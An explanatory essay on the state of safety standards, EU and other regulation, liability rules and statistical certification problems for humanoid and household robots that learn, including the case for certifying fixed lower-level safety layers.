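Humanoids still have no finished international safety standard. IEEE (2025), an engineering association, found that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stay upright without actively balancing. BSI, the British standards body, explains why the existing standards don't fully cover walking robots. The industrial standard doesn't address the risks of moving around, the one for driverless trucks excludes machines that balance actively, and the one for personal robots doesn't cover factories.

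A new standard, ISO 25785-1, should fill part of this gap. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* describes a committee draft for robots that could become unstable without power. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't apply to homes. According to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which implies publication in 2028. Novanta makes robot parts and participates in the working group.

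The safety standard ISO 13482, which covers household robots, dates from 2014. A replacement had reached the final approval stage by June 2026, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home robot safety is all about relationships* (2026), the South Korean policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee objects that the replacement covers how to identify hazards and assess risks but sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement.

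In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It covers emergency stops, the risk of trapping people, and machines whose behaviour evolves by itself. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, so it is more relevant to robots.

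In 2025 Perlo and colleagues criticised the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act for overlapping in confusing ways. One of their examples is that the Machinery Regulation requires makers to keep data on safety decisions for a year, while the AI Act requires at least six months. A company can satisfy both by keeping the data for a year, although Perlo and colleagues call the requirements contradictory. A more serious problem is the Machinery Regulation's rule that a machine must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". That rule suits a robot that sorts brackets, but it is unclear what it would mean for a robot that people buy because it can do almost anything.

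China published a national framework of standards for humanoids and embodied AI in early 2026, including a part on safety and ethics. The framework mainly lists the standards the country needs, and many of the detailed ones don't exist yet. Perlo and colleagues note that China has also regulated wireless software updates for self-driving vehicles because an update can hide or introduce a defect, which is a concern for household robots too.

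If a robot hurts someone, it may be hard to say who should pay. Suppose a software company updates a humanoid's model, and a week later the robot starts a fire when its owner tells it to clean the cooker. The owner, the software company and the robot's maker could all blame one another. A new EU directive makes it somewhat easier to decide who is liable for products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and can hold makers liable for defects that arise from updates or from what a machine learns after sale. Britain has gone further for driverless cars. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a designated company answerable for how the car drives itself, and Perlo and colleagues suggest that other robots need a company in a similar role.

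They also note that nobody has a settled process for certifying robots that can enter homes, shops and schools, and that it isn't clear which regulator would do it. Laboratories that test locks and materials can't be expected to evaluate an AI. Rules on "black boxes" that record what a robot sensed before an accident are vague, as are rules on who monitors robots after sale. Some of these details may have changed since they wrote, but the unfinished ISO standards suggest that the main problem remains.

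### Certifying a robot that learns

Traditional certification assumes that people will use the same machine an inspector tested. An industrial arm that repeats one program nearly meets this assumption, since engineers can list its movements and check its stopping distance. Perlo and colleagues point out that nobody can test a general robot exhaustively, so the evidence for its safety has to be statistical.

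Statistical evidence takes a lot of time. If dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate, and a test has found none, the number of hours needed to be 95% confident that the rate is below λ per hour is

T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

Testing a robot to the standard of one dangerous failure per million hours, which engineers already apply to safety functions, would take three million hours. A thousand robots running around the clock would need about four months, which is expensive but feasible for one version of the software. If the developer releases an update every month, no version will finish the test before the next one replaces it. A robot that learns continuously in its owner's home has the same problem, because it changes slightly every day.

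Simulation and careful comparison with the previous version could save much of this time, but it is still uncertain whether a robot that is safe in simulation would be safe in real homes. ISO is drafting requirements for the data that developers use to train and test humanoids. Better data would make a learned system easier to assess but wouldn't show how it will behave next year.

The old methods should still work for the parts that don't learn. An inspector can certify a speed filter, its distance sensor, the motors' maximum force and the off switch, and these can stay the same while the network above them changes every week. This is the best reason to build robots in layers, because it could give people real assurance that a robot won't hit them hard, even if it runs on an AI that nobody fully understands.

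The same method can't provide that assurance against harms that depend on meaning, such as giving someone the wrong pills. A fixed filter that caught that mistake would have to understand medicine, which would make it too complex to certify in the same way. Regulators could limit a robot to tasks for which its maker had good evidence that it was safe, and require new tests after any large update. A robot might start with laundry and be allowed to handle medicines later. An embodied AGI would be hard to license this way, because much of its value would come from doing tasks nobody had thought to list.
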